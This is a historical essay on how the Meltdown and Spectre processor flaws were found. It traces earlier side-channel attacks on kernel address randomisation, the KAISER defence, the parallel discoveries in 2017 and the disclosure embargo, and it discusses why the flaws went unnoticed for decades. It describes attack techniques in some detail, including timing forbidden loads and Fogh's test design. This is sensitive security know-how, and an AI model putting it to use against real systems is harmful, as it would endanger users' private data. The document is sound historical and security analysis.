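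Hund and colleagues, like Yarom and Falkner, listed speculative execution as a source of noise they had to work around. Their preferred defence was to make the operating system's exception handler always take the same time, which stopped the double page fault attack when they tried it.

### Removing the operating system from the measurement

That defence works only if the exception goes through the operating system. Jang, Lee and Kim (2016), in *Breaking Kernel Address Space Layout Randomization with Intel TSX*, avoided the operating system by using Intel's transactional memory. The program starts a timer, opens a transaction and reads a kernel address inside it. The processor cancels the transaction and, without notifying the kernel, jumps to the program's own recovery code, which stops the timer.

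With the kernel's handler out of the way, the signal was much clearer. On a Core i7-6700K, the fastest read took 209 cycles for a page that existed and 240 for one that didn't. Jang and colleagues found the start of the kernel on all three major operating systems, with every result correct:

| Operating system | Possible positions | Time to find the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 64 | 5 milliseconds |
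| OS X | 256 | 31 milliseconds |
| Windows 10 | 8,192 | 797 milliseconds |

The attack also mapped all 6,147 pages in the kernel and module areas of Linux in about 0.2 seconds, and it worked from a rented Amazon virtual machine.

They then used the processor's built-in event counters to find the cause. In a million reads of a kernel page that existed, the processor failed to find the translation in the TLB only 84 times, compared with about two million times in a million reads of a missing page. This supports the explanation Hund and colleagues had given.

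An attempted jump to a page of kernel code failed after 181 cycles, and one to a page of kernel data after 226. The counters showed that the TLB did not cause the difference. Jang and colleagues conjectured that the processor had already fetched, decoded and cached the kernel's instructions, and refused the jump only when it tried to run them. If so, the processor was handling the contents of forbidden memory as well as its address, although the attack could measure only the delay.

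Jang and colleagues' program was also closer to Meltdown than anyone realised. Inside the transaction, it loaded a value from a kernel address into a register. Meltdown starts with the same load and adds two more instructions. They timed how long the load took to fail and had no reason to ask what the register held before then.

### Prefetching kernel addresses

At the same conference in October 2016, *Prefetch Side-Channel Attacks*, by Gruss, Maurice, Fogh, Moritz Lipp and others, presented a way to probe the kernel without causing an exception. Lipp was later first author of the Meltdown paper. The attack relied on prefetch instructions, which programs use to load data they will soon need. These instructions fail silently when the address is forbidden.

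Intel's manuals advise programmers not to prefetch addresses their program doesn't own. In their August 2016 talk *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour To See Into Kernel Mode And Break KASLR*, Fogh and Gruss joked that "there is no reason why anyone would measure the execution time".

The time a prefetch took depended on how far the processor got through the four levels of page tables, since a lookup stops early if an entry is missing. On one laptop chip, a prefetch took 181 cycles if the data was cached and 383 if the page existed but its data was not cached. If the page didn't exist, it took between 222 and 246 cycles, depending on the level at which the lookup stopped. The attacker could therefore learn the size of each page as well as whether it existed.

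A second technique, a variation on Flush+Reload, tests whether a kernel address and one of the program's own addresses map to the same physical memory. The program flushes a line of its own memory from the cache, prefetches the kernel address, and then times a read of its own line. If the two addresses match, the prefetch brings the line back into the cache and the read is fast. Linux mapped all physical memory into the kernel's part of the address space, so every page of the program also had a kernel address to search for. For a 2 MB page there are 512 candidates per gigabyte of memory, and the search took about 46 seconds per gigabyte on an Amazon virtual machine.

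An attacker can use the result in an exploit by putting data in its own page and then directing the kernel to the kernel's address for that page. SMEP and SMAP don't prevent this because they guard against the kernel using a program's own addresses. On Windows, which had no direct map of physical memory, Gruss and colleagues timed prefetches after system calls to find a particular driver. This took about 12 seconds on Windows 10 and just under 500 seconds on Windows 7.

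They said the second technique worked because prefetch instructions lack a permission check. According to the later re-analysis in *Speculative Dereferencing*, that explanation was wrong, and the effect came from the kernel speculatively using addresses that the attacking program had left in the processor's registers. If so, an attack published in 2016 already relied on discarded kernel instructions that loaded a cache line of the attacker's choosing.

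### Collisions in the branch target buffer

The branch predictor also leaked the kernel's address. In *Jump Over ASLR*, also from October 2016, Evtyushkin, Ponomarev and Abu-Ghazaleh first worked out which parts of a branch's address an Intel Haswell chip uses to find its entry in the branch target buffer. They placed branches in two programs at addresses that shared an entry, then changed one address bit at a time to see which changes stopped the branches sharing it. Only the lowest 31 bits mattered, the figure Horn also gives. A kernel branch at 0xffffffffa9fe8756 therefore shares an entry with a program's branch at 0xa9fe8756, an address that any program can use.

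To find the kernel, the attacker picks a kernel branch that is easy to trigger. Evtyushkin and colleagues chose one in the code that opens files, and triggered it by asking for a file with too long a name. Their Linux version allowed 512 positions for the kernel, so the branch had 512 possible addresses. For each one, the attacker's program puts a jump of its own at the matching address, makes the system call, and times its jump. At the right address the jump is clearly slower, because the kernel's branch has overwritten the shared entry, so the processor fetches instructions from the wrong place and has to start again. With 50 measurements per position, the search took about 60 milliseconds.

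The attack also worked between two ordinary programs on the same core, and could recover 18 of the 29 address bits that Linux randomises. In both cases the attacker learned a branch's address. Evtyushkin and colleagues treated the fetch from the wrong place as a source of delay to measure, as Acıiçmez and his co-authors had done in 2007.

Felix Wilhelm, a security researcher, extended the attack to hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. A customer's virtual machine could then find out where its hypervisor was in memory. Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, thinks that Horn mentioned Wilhelm's work as an inspiration. In Wilhelm's attack, the hypervisor's branches disturb the attacker's predictions. Horn's attack, variant 2 of Spectre, reverses this by using the attacker's branches to disturb the hypervisor's predictions.

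### KAISER

The attacks by Hund, Jang and Gruss and their colleagues all depended on the kernel's pages being in the attacking program's memory map. An obvious defence was to remove those pages from the map. Jang and colleagues called this impractical because the processor would have to empty the TLB at every system call. Gruss and colleagues estimated a slowdown of 0.06% to 5.09% and recommended the change for all major operating systems.

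Much of the same group then built it for Linux and described it in *KASLR is Dead* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017). They named it KAISER, for "Kernel Address Isolation to have Side channels Efficiently Removed". Each program gets two maps. The one used while the program runs contains the program's memory and almost none of the kernel. When the program enters the kernel, the processor switches to the other, which contains everything. The top-level tables of the two maps sit next to each other in physical memory, so the kernel can switch by changing a single bit in the register that points to the current map.

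Some of the kernel has to stay in the first map, because the processor needs it before it can switch:

- the table that tells the processor where to go when an interrupt or exception occurs
- the code that enters and leaves the kernel
- a data area for each core
- the stacks on which the kernel saves a program's registers

On a Skylake desktop, KAISER slowed a set of standard benchmarks by 0.28% on average and 0.68% at most, much less than Jang and colleagues had feared. The KAISER team's measurements suggested that recent Intel chips label TLB entries by map and so don't need to empty the whole TLB each time the processor switches maps. The team expected a larger slowdown on older machines.

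KAISER worked against all three attacks. Without it, for example, a cancelled transaction took 226, 270 or 299 cycles, depending on whether the page held code, held data or didn't exist. With it, all three cases took 300. The team left out the branch target buffer attack, which they had been unable to reproduce on Skylake, where nobody had yet worked out how the buffer was organised. Even with page-table isolation switched on, Kim, Shin and Choi (2023) could still identify which kernel modules a machine had loaded, in 2.24 milliseconds and with 99.84% accuracy.

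KAISER was meant to protect kernel addresses. Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64*, offered the code to Linux developers on 4 May 2017, writing that many researchers considered KASLR "basically" dead and presenting KAISER as the fix. Neither that message nor the paper mentions a program reading the kernel's data. Lipp, Gruss and Schwarz point out in *AMD Prefetch Attacks through Power and Time* that the same patch later stopped both the prefetch attack and Meltdown on Intel processors.

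### "Surrounded on all sides"

In his account of the discovery, published two days after the disclosure in January 2018, Fogh lists what researchers knew by the end of 2016. They knew that the processor did more work than necessary when a program read a kernel address, and that branch prediction leaked information between programs and the kernel. Some, including Fogh, had also started to look for leaks in the parts of the processor that execute instructions. He concludes that Meltdown was "surrounded on all sides" by the work of many groups that had not seen the flaw itself.

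This is a judgement made with hindsight, because Fogh already knew where the flaw was when he chose the papers for his list. He says other people would choose different ones. He also writes that nobody knew there was a bug in the blind spot, and he thinks most researchers didn't believe there was one.

Their doubts were reasonable given the evidence they had. The double page fault attack and the timed reads of Jang and colleagues showed that Intel chips translated forbidden addresses, but Meltdown also needs the chip to pass the data at those addresses to other instructions. The prefetch attack seemed to show that the data could reach the cache, but a cache routinely holds other programs' data that an attacker can't read. A chip that translated forbidden addresses but never passed on their data would have produced the same timings in both translation attacks, and nobody had published a test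 that could distinguish such a chip from Intel's.

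## How did several groups put the pieces together in 2017?

Four researchers or teams ran such a test in 2017. Anders Fogh published his in July and wrongly concluded that Intel's chips don't pass on kernel data. Jann Horn had already reported the flaw to Intel by then, and two more teams found it around the start of December. By that time, Horn and a group around Paul Kocher had also found Spectre, independently of each other.

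### Fogh and the sceptics in Graz

Fogh was a security consultant at G DATA Advanced Analytics and did most of his processor research in his spare time. In August 2016 he shared a hotel room with Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology at the Black Hat conference, where they were presenting their prefetch attack. They discussed replacing the prefetch with an ordinary read of kernel memory. In *Transient-Execution Attacks and Defenses*, Gruss (2020) recalls arguing that his students, like programmers everywhere, read kernel memory by accident all the time, so somebody would have noticed a leak long ago. According to the Daily Herald's *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*, he also told Fogh that chip makers would have found such a flaw in testing.

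The argument about students is incomplete, because an accidental read of kernel memory ends in an exception and the program never sees the value. To notice the leak, a programmer would have to deliberately flush the candidate cache lines, use the value to choose an address, and then time access to those lines.

Before the Black Hat talk, Intel contacted the Graz group about the prefetch results, one of which seemed to show kernel data entering the cache. Intel couldn't reproduce that result and, according to Gruss, decided not to investigate further.

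Fogh tried again in November 2016 with Michael Schwarz, another Graz researcher. Schwarz recalls answering that it would be such a major blunder by Intel "that it can't be possible".

Fogh made the connection to speculative execution in December 2016 or January 2017, while he was preparing a talk on covert channels. At first he wanted only another attack on KASLR, a version of Hund's double page fault that ran inside speculative execution. He called the project "undead KASLR". He soon saw that the attack might also read the kernel's data, though he didn't believe it would work. Fogh says he continued largely because his friend Halvar Flake encouraged him in February.

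On 20 March 2017, during someone else's talk at the Troopers security conference, he got a Spectre-style attack to work for the first time. The target was SimpleVisor, a small hypervisor to which he had added his own code.

Later that month Fogh visited Graz to work on another project and pitched the idea there. Gruss, Schwarz and Fogh himself were all very sceptical, and none of them had time, so they agreed to finish their existing work first.

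The Graz group already had an odd result of its own. It had built a defence that runs cryptographic code inside one of Intel's memory transactions, after loading every cache line the code might use. If one of those lines leaves the cache, the processor cancels the transaction, so an attacker should learn nothing. A tiny leak remained, which the group reported in a 2017 paper but couldn't explain. Gruss now attributes it to instructions that keep running briefly while the processor cancels the transaction.

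### Horn's report of 1 June

Horn was 22 and worked in Zurich for Google's Project Zero. In late April 2017 he began reading Intel's manuals to check that the hardware could handle a demanding piece of code he had written, according to *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018). He learned from them that data fetched after a wrong guess stays in the cache. He realised that the code he was working on "might potentially leak secret data", and then that the problem could extend well beyond that code.

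Horn discussed it with his colleague Felix Wilhelm, who pointed him to Wilhelm's own work on hypervisors and the branch predictor. Horn calls what followed "a big aha moment". *The Story of Meltdown and Spectre* (Horn and Gruss, 2018) sums up the step from Wilhelm's attack to variant 2 with the question "Why not also the other way round?"

On 5 May, the day after Gruss posted the KAISER patch, Horn (2017) asked him in *x86_64* why the patch needed a particular piece of code for switching stacks, and copied Fogh. Horn did not mention speculation in the message. He and Fogh were on the same email thread while each was working separately on the same kind of flaw. Horn later recommended KAISER as the defence against Meltdown.

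Horn had borrowed a computer for some of his tests from an older colleague, Robert Swiecki, who also advised him on how to approach the chip makers. Horn reported his findings to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June.

That report covered both variants of Spectre but not Meltdown. Horn says in a footnote to his published account that his team had considered reading the kernel's memory directly but had judged success "unlikely". The team later found by testing that such reads worked, and reported this before Fogh's post of 28 July. Gruss dates the discovery to June. The Daily Herald reported that Horn found both flaws in April, but his footnote contradicts this.

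Horn's team therefore started with much the same expectation as the Graz group, but they could probably test it with less work. They already had working code that recovered data from discarded instructions, and Meltdown uses the same pattern of instructions in the attacker's own program.

### Fogh's negative result

Fogh returned to the project in July, working in the evenings, after an injury to his climbing partner gave him more free time. This time he tried to read the kernel's data directly. He wrote up the outcome on a Friday morning before leaving on holiday, and published it on 28 July.

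Fogh reasoned that if Intel followed Tomasulo's algorithm exactly, a forbidden load would pass on its value like any other. For this to leak kernel memory, four assumptions had to hold:

1. The processor keeps running later instructions after it has flagged the forbidden load.
2. Those instructions run before the load retires.
3. They can bring lines into the cache.
4. They receive the data that the load fetched.

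To win the race in the second assumption, he put 300 additions in front of the forbidden load. Each addition needed the previous one's result, so the processor had to run them one at a time, and the load couldn't retire until they had all finished. The chip had two units that could do these additions, so one was always free for the attack. To get the kernel data into the cache, he made a system call that used the data, then prefetched its address.

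He saw no way to test the first three assumptions separately, so he tested them together on a Core i3-5005U, a chip from Intel's Broadwell generation. His program loaded a kernel value he knew to be 0, added it to an address in the program's own memory, and loaded from the resulting address. He then timed a read of that original address. Over 1,000 runs, leaving out the ten slowest, the read took 71 cycles on average. When he removed the second load, the read took 286. The second load could never retire, so the difference shows that discarded work had left a line in the cache.

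That experiment couldn't test the fourth assumption because the kernel value was 0, so a chip that passed on a zero instead of the real data would have given the same timings. He repeated it with a kernel value of 4,096. If the chip passed on the real value, the second load would now fetch a line one page further on, and the read of his own address would be slow.

| What the chip does after the forbidden load | Read when the kernel value is 0 | Read when the kernel value is 4,096 |
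|---|---|---|
| stops the later instructions | slow | slow |
| passes on the real value | fast | slow |
| passes on a zero | fast | fast |
| *Fogh's measurement* | fast | fast |

He also looked for the line one page further on and found it wasn't in the cache. He inferred that Intel "null's the result when the access is not allowed". As a last check, he inserted an instruction that added 4,096 to whatever the load had returned, and he detected its result in the cache too.

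### Why his conclusion was wrong

Fogh correctly measured that the chip passed on zeros in those runs, but he mistakenly treated this as a fixed property of Intel's design. The same chip can pass on a zero in one run and the real value in the next. Horn's team saw the same false zeros when the data was not sufficiently cached, "at least after repeated read attempts".

The prefetch in Fogh's set-up may have worked against him. He relied on the 2016 prefetch result, which researchers later traced to a different cause, so the instruction may have been useless or even harmful. When Horn's team issued a prefetch after a system call, its own attack stopped working, and the team had "no clue why".

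The other was leaving out the slowest runs. This was harmless in the first experiment, where a slow run was probably interference, but in the second a slow read indicated success. Fogh doesn't say whether he trimmed those results too. If he did, he could have thrown away up to ten successful reads in a thousand. Successes can't have been common, however, since his direct check for the other line also found nothing.

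The chip's generation wasn't the obstacle. Cyberus, a German security company, later read kernel memory on a Broadwell machine, and Gruss writes that Fogh's published code works unchanged on certain machines. A single run that reliably returned 4,096 would have shown that the chip leaks, but even a thousand zeros could show only that the code had failed on the machine tested.

Fogh reported two positive results alongside the failure, under the heading "Pandoras box": an attacker could recover the results of discarded instructions, and speculation continued after a program violated the boundary between itself and the kernel. He added that attackers could probably influence what the processor ran speculatively, for example through the branch target buffer. He later explained that the heading referred to his unfinished work on Spectre, which he was sure would succeed but wanted to check before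 writing about it. The Daily Herald reports that this part of the post drew little reaction.

### Kocher's route to Spectre

Kocher had given up his full-time job at the chip company Rambus and was studying the trade-off between speed and security. His work on Spectre began with a question from a colleague, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*. Slides by Kocher and colleagues attribute the question to Mike Hamburg: "Are there any security implications from speculative execution?"

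Kocher reasoned by analogy with fault attacks, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's clock or power supply until it makes errors. A program that is secure when run correctly may be insecure when the chip makes errors, and almost any kind of error is exploitable. A processor that guesses wrong at a branch also runs the program incorrectly for a moment, without any outside disturbance. Kocher concluded in his slides that, in effect, "fault attack hardware is built-in". The processor discards the faulty results, but an attacker can recover them through a side channel.

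This route differed from Fogh's and Horn's. It doesn't involve kernel addresses, and it leads naturally to Spectre, where the victim is a correct program that the processor runs incorrectly. Gruss describes Kocher's work as focused on leaks from one ordinary program to another.

Daniel Genkin, another of the Spectre researchers, traces the idea further back. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he and Yuval Yarom, who had developed Flush+Reload, met Hamburg at a conference in Santa Barbara in autumn 2016, when exploiting the design of processors was "just an idea floating around". They met Kocher at the following year's conference in Taiwan, where they realized how bad the problem was. Gruss dates Kocher's first experiments to around March 2017, which is consistent with Genkin's account if Kocher was already experimenting when he met Genkin and Yarom.

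Kocher says in *Technical Projects* that he chose the name Spectre and that Horn independently found similar problems. Kocher informed Intel, Microsoft and other manufacturers. Knowledge at Wharton dates his report to Intel to December 2017.

### The Linux patches as a clue

Intel told Microsoft about Horn's report soon after 1 June, and the large technology companies began to prepare fixes in private. This was difficult for Linux, whose developers discuss every proposed change in public. By autumn the Graz group had noticed that programmers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working intensively on KAISER and pressing the Linux developers to accept it. Schwarz told the Daily Herald that people who submit changes to Linux usually explain them, but "on some of the things they didn't explain".

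Amazon found that one patch increased the time for certain operations by about 400%, but still argued that every Linux user should have it. This made no sense to Gruss, because the patch was supposed to repair KASLR, which mattered to only a small share of users. Intel also asked the Graz group to sign off on a heavily revised version of the patch, describing it as protection against attacks on KASLR. Gruss and his colleagues did not know about the embargo and found the request odd.

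Cyberus succeeded first. One evening in late November, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer and co-founder of the company, discussed Fogh's post with friends in Dresden, then went home and tried the idea on his own computer. By 2 a.m. he had code that suggested Fogh had been right to suspect the processor. He told Werner Haas, the company's chief technology officer. Cyberus's finished code, running as an ordinary program, read the start of a kernel table, and every byte matched a legitimate copy.

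The Graz group assigned the topic to a student as a project on 28 November. Gruss writes that the group still didn't plan to give it priority, but its members began to worry about what would happen if the student found a serious flaw, and decided to investigate the topic themselves. Schwarz instead emphasises the suspicious patches. Both may have contributed, and the patches help explain why the group took a student project so seriously.

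On Sunday 3 December the Graz researchers' test worked. Gruss told Reuters he was "really shocked" to see his tool print the addresses of private websites from his Firefox browser, as quoted in Slashdot's *How a Researcher Hacked His Own Computer*. Schwarz recalls that they first assumed they had made a mistake. They reported the flaw to Intel the next day, at about the same time as Cyberus did.

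The three discoveries of Meltdown were not independent. Prescher started from Fogh's July post. The Graz group had heard the idea from Fogh and was reacting partly to patches that existed because of Horn's report. "We were several teams, and we had clues where to start," Gruss told Davies, adding that Horn was working from scratch. Horn drew on Wilhelm's research and other published work, but Fogh confirms that Horn had reported his findings before the July post, so he couldn't have seen it. Independent discovery is a better description of Spectre, which Horn and Kocher's group both found, with Fogh's unpublished demonstration as a third case.

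### The embargo and the disclosure

The Graz group and Cyberus heard nothing from Intel for more than a week after their reports. On 13 December Intel told them that Horn and others had already reported the flaws. Intel was reluctant to let the newcomers contribute, according to the Daily Herald, but put them in touch with the other researchers when they pressed. Horn says he had no contact with Intel for months after June, until it called him in early December. But a Google spokesman told Davies that Horn and Project Zero had been in regular contact with Intel.

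The Graz group began working with Kocher's team in mid-December, Gruss said in a Reuters interview that Profit reprinted. They planned a single paper at first, then wrote two because the flaws differ so much in their consequences and fixes. About ten researchers held a call every two days and worked through Christmas.

The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, 222 days after Horn's first report. Researchers usually allow about 90 days, but even the longer period was enough only for software repairs. At the National Academies' workshop, Kocher estimated that manufacturers could take up to 30 years to stop making vulnerable chips altogether, even if new designs already existed.

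The secret came out before 9 January. As activity around KAISER grew on the Linux mailing list, outsiders began to guess at the reason. An AMD engineer then wrote on the list that his company's design "does not allow memory references, including speculative references, that access higher privileged data", which implied that Intel's chips did. Somebody also leaked a draft of the Spectre paper to journalists. The Register published a story on 2 January, and within hours, on 3 January, several researchers outside the embargo had reproduced the attacks.

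The companies gave up the embargo that day, before some patches were ready. Intel issued a statement at noon Pacific time and held a conference call two hours later. Shortly before the call, AMD said in a statement that its products faced little or no risk.

Kocher called the disclosure process "an absolute mess" in a talk covered by SearchSecurity's *Paul Kocher weighs in on Spectre flaws, vulnerability disclosure* (2018). He thought everyone had meant well but too many people had known. He had been through something similar in the 1990s, when he found that a chip's power consumption can reveal its keys. In an oral history interview, Yost and Kocher discuss how an Australian newspaper printed enough detail about that work for a capable reader to reconstruct it. Kocher saw no good answer either time. When a flaw affects so many products, so many people need to know about it that the secret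 leaks.

Nobody can say whether anyone had found the flaws earlier and kept quiet. Security expert Bruce Schneier said in *When Performance Is Pursued Above All*, in Communications of the ACM, that "we have no idea" whether the US National Security Agency or another country had exploited them. The attacks leave very few traces, as Genkin pointed out, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none.

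## Why did nobody combine the pieces sooner?

In a talk in early 2018, Paul Kocher said the flaws "should have been found 15 years ago", and not by him in his spare time after he had left his job (McLellan 2018, *Paul Kocher*). Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, wasn't surprised that chip designers had built insecure hardware for 20 years, but he was surprised "that it took 20 years to discover it".

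People have offered several explanations that apply to different parts of the delay, which can be divided into three periods. From 1995 to 2005, chips speculated, but nobody had published a program that could spy on another through the cache. From 2005 to 2014, researchers had such programs, and companies began to rent out virtual machines on shared hardware. From 2014 to 2017, researchers also had Flush+Reload, which is precise and simple to use. The first period matters mainly for Spectre, because firm evidence for the Meltdown flaw goes back only to Intel's chips of 2008.

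An explanation of the delay also has to account for Kocher, Fogh and Horn independently arriving at Spectre in the spring of 2017. If discovery had been equally likely at any moment in the 22 years from 1995, the chance of three independent discoveries all falling within six months of each other would be about 1 in 650 (3*r*² − 2*r*³, where *r* = 0.5/22). So conditions probably changed not long before 2017. A belief or habit that stayed the same throughout can explain why the flaws were hard to see, but not why three people saw them at almost the same time.

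Fogh thinks years of published research had put the discovery within reach. He compares studying processors to mapping an unknown country, where everyone starts from the edge of the same map and so tends to explore in the same directions. For example, before he and Daniel Gruss began to collaborate, both had studied a leak through the row buffer in main memory, and both had found the prefetch attack on KASLR.

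### Discarded work counted as harmless

Kocher, Horn and their co-authors write in the Spectre paper that people had assumed a processor's wrong guesses were safe because it reverts the results after briefly running a program incorrectly. Paul Turner, a Google engineer who worked on the repairs, described the same assumption in 2018 at Hot Chips, a conference for processor designers. The Next Platform (2018) quotes his summary of what designers used to believe about a wrong guess: "It can't be observed and there are no side effects."

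The assumption fits the definition of a correct processor, which covers results but not timing. Hill points out in *Why 'Correct' Computers Can Leak Your Information* that the microarchitecture, which the definition leaves to the designers, "is all about timing". Its purpose is to make the computer fast, so it inevitably affects timing.

A chip that passes forbidden data to later instructions and then discards those instructions still produces every result that the definition requires. Testing the chip against the definition therefore couldn't catch the flaw, although Gruss had argued in 2016 that chip makers would have found such a flaw in testing. Because the chips met the definition, Intel could also say after the disclosure that they worked as specified.

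A stricter rule might not have helped. During a discussion at Hot Chips, an audience member proposed that a new definition start from a simple principle, no access without authorization. Mark Hill, a computer architect at the University of Wisconsin, welcomed the idea but replied that "that is just what the original architects thought they were doing" (McLellan, 2018, *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 3*). The architects had some reason to think so, because the permission bit did keep forbidden values out of a program's official results.

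The definition of a correct chip didn't change between 1995 and 2017, so it can't explain the timing of the discovery, but people's reliance on it did change. Until 2005 almost everyone relied on it. After that, researchers who worked on cache attacks knew that a correct chip could leak information through timing, but they checked only the instructions that a program officially runs, as the rules for constant-time code show. Kocher found Spectre by treating a wrong guess as a fault in the running program, and Horn found it after reading that data fetched on a wrong guess stays in the cache. Both started by looking at discarded work, which suggests that the habit of ignoring it had been an obstacle.

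### What AMD did differently

AMD's chips met the same definition of correctness as Intel's but didn't have the Meltdown flaw. If AMD's designers withheld forbidden data because they saw that discarded instructions could leak it, someone in the industry understood the danger long before 2017.

AMD's statements around the time of the disclosure described what its chips do but not why its designers built them that way. AMD's other choices suggest the designers weren't thinking about this kind of leak. Kocher pointed out in his talk that AMD's chips are vulnerable to Spectre, although AMD had at first said they weren't. A designer who feared leaks from discarded work would have had the same reason to prevent Spectre.

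Chip designers had ordinary reasons to withhold the data from a forbidden load, since the program never gets a usable result and any work that depends on it is wasted. *After Meltdown and Spectre* (McLellan, 2019) explains that most processors delay the exception until the load retires, because handling exceptions speculatively is too complicated. Until then, the chip can either supply the data or withhold it, and both choices are correct. AMD's processors withheld it, while Intel's supplied it, as did some designs from IBM, Apple, ARM and Samsung. That so many companies supplied the data suggests that their design rules gave them no reason not to.

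AMD's immunity to Meltdown was therefore probably a lucky by-product, though only its designers could confirm this. AMD did show that a company could withhold the data and still sell fast processors. In the interview *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years*, Fogh guessed that Intel could have avoided the flaw by doing something "relatively easy", but stressed that he isn't a chip designer.

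The difference between Intel's and AMD's chips was partly known by 2013, when Hund and colleagues found that an AMD chip, unlike Intel's, stored no translation for a forbidden address. For the next few years, researchers used Intel's behaviour only to locate the kernel in memory.

### What people expected a side channel to reveal

According to Hill and colleagues, many people before Spectre, especially computer architects who didn't work on security or cryptography, considered side channels "at most a modest concern" for private companies. The US Department of Defense had taken them more seriously, addressing them in its "Orange Book", the criteria for secure computers that it issued between 1983 and 1985.

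Side channels could sometimes reveal a whole secret. Hill and colleagues describe a 1970s attack on the password check in TENEX, an operating system. TENEX compared a user's guess with the stored password one letter at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. The attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. Place the guess in memory so that its first letter is the last byte of one page and the rest is on the next page.
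2. Set up the next page so that the attacker's program gets a signal if TENEX reads from it.
3. Submit the guess. If the signal arrives, TENEX went on to the second letter, so the first letter was right.
4. Move the guess back by one byte and repeat for the second letter.

With this signal, an attacker can guess an eight-letter password one letter at a time, which takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses with a 26-letter alphabet, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

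TENEX leaked because of how its programmers had written the check, and a different check would have stopped the attack. Hennessy and Patterson (2019) observe in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* that most later side-channel attacks also succeeded because of a flaw in the software. Developers changed how OpenSSL looked up numbers in a table and how GnuPG did its calculations. Because programmers could repair each leak, people had little reason to suspect the chip. It also seemed to follow that a secret could leak only through something its owner's program did with it, so nobody expected a side channel to reveal a secret that the program never used to choose a branch or an address.

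This belief explains little before 2005, when there were few published attacks to generalise from. It was strongest in the following decade, and Acıiçmez and his co-authors stated a version of it outright in 2007. Between 2013 and 2016, attacks on KASLR weakened it by revealing facts about the kernel that didn't depend on how a cryptographic routine was written. Those attacks revealed only addresses, but by August 2016 Fogh and Gruss were discussing whether a program could read the kernel's data too. The belief therefore weakened shortly before Spectre and Meltdown were discovered, as would be expected if it had helped cause the delay.

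### Architects and security researchers worked apart

Schneier believed that processor designers weren't thinking about security and lacked the expertise to find the flaws, while the people who had that expertise were busy with ordinary software flaws. Kocher made a similar complaint in the Taipei Times (2018): "The processor people were looking at performance and not looking at security."

Some leading architects have largely accepted that they overlooked the problem. John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet and co-author of a standard textbook on processor design, told the Hot Chips audience that "some of us missed this problem for somewhere between 15 and 20 years". To explain why designers had concentrated on speed, he recalled Bill Gates complaining that customers compared word processors by checklist and bought the one with the most features, not the one that worked best. For processors,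 Hennessy said, the first item on the list is speed. He doubted that anyone before 2018 would have accepted a slower chip for better security, but added, "To be fair, we never asked that question until now."

Designers accepted larger, less energy-efficient chips because customers wanted speed. Shekhar Borkar, who spent 35 years at Intel and directed microprocessor research there, described the tradeoff at ISCA's 2021 panel *The Microprocessor at 50*. Out-of-order and speculative execution almost doubled the area of a chip compared with the previous generation, and the chips used energy less efficiently. But programs ran faster, and Borkar said, "That's what everybody wanted".

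Hennessy and Patterson trace the neglect further back. In the 1970s, architects put a lot of effort into security features, such as protection rings (nested levels of privilege) and capabilities (tokens that a program needs to use a particular piece of memory). Operating systems for personal computers hardly used them, because their makers assumed that nobody on the machine was hostile. The features also slowed programs down, so chip makers dropped them. Intel's capability-based processor, the iAPX 432 of 1981, was very slow, and the company discontinued it in 1986.

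Computer architects and security researchers also published in different places. Hill and colleagues write that architecture conferences had too few papers about attacks, and security conferences perhaps too many. In CRA's *A Primer on the Meltdown Spectre Hardware Security Design Flaws* (2018), Hill introduced his slides as the work of "a computer architect, not a security expert". Jon Masters of the Linux company Red Hat, another member of the Hot Chips panel, said that many software people had never heard of speculation until recently. Kocher says in his oral history with Yost that almost all his projects drew on three or four fields, and that many of the experts he spends time with know only one.

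Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's post, said that hardware engineers like him had known about security holes below the level programmers see, and had assumed that operating system developers knew too. This is one man's recollection, and his examples are not about speculation, but it shows how each side could leave the problem to the other.

The split between chip designers and security researchers explains why chip makers missed the flaws better than it explains why security researchers did. Some researchers worked across it. Ruby Lee, a computer architect, published work with Zhenghong Wang in 2006 on speculation as a covert channel, and Acıiçmez and his co-authors were security researchers who knew the branch predictor in detail. The gap had narrowed further by 2016, when Evtyushkin and colleagues presented their attack on KASLR at MICRO, a leading conference on processor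 design. The people who found Spectre were not chip designers, and the fact that prompted Horn's work was in Intel's public manuals.

### Easier targets and smaller rewards

In his interview, Fogh described processors as black boxes that nobody understands completely. Software is easier to study because anyone can put a program through a disassembler, which turns it back into readable instructions. He recalled that around 2000, security researchers joked that if you could find one common kind of text-handling operation in a program, you had an attack. When software attacks were that easy to find, few people would spend months studying a processor.

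Processor research also paid little. Fogh put most bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, at about $1,000, and a researcher might find nothing. That left the work to universities, hobbyists and people whose clients paid them for other security work.

The people who found the flaws fit this description. Fogh worked in the evenings, Kocher was between jobs and the Graz group was at a university. Horn did have a full-time job finding security flaws, but Google paid him whether or not any particular idea worked.

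Attackers also had less to gain in the early years. On a single-user home computer, a hostile program could usually read the user's files already, so it didn't need to attack the processor. That changed when web pages began to run complex JavaScript and, as Hennessy and Patterson note, when cloud computing put potential adversaries on the same physical machine.

These conditions became more favorable at about the right time. According to Fogh, software became harder to attack, the security profession grew immensely, and research on processors picked up. If more people were looking, several of them were more likely to find the same flaw within a few months of each other. Money and easy targets may be enough to explain why nobody looked closely before 2005, but they explain less about the following decade, when cryptographers were already studying caches and predictors and publishing without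 expecting bounties.

Secrecy about chip designs is a weaker explanation. Kocher complained that no company publishes how its branch predictor works, and this secrecy did make variant 2 of Spectre harder, since Horn had to work out the predictor's behaviour by experiment. But variant 1 requires knowing only that processors guess at branches and that the data they fetch stays in the cache. Outsiders couldn't learn from documents whether an Intel chip passed on forbidden data, but they could test it with three instructions and a timer.

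### Whether the tools were missing

Flush+Reload made the attacks of 2017 easier, but Percival's covert channel shows that they didn't have to wait for it. In 2005 the channel carried 400 kilobytes a second, 40 times the rate at which Kocher and colleagues' first variant 1 program read data and 200 times the rate of Horn's attack on the Linux kernel. Percival's essay *Some thoughts on Spectre and Meltdown* begins the story of the two attacks with his work in late 2004.

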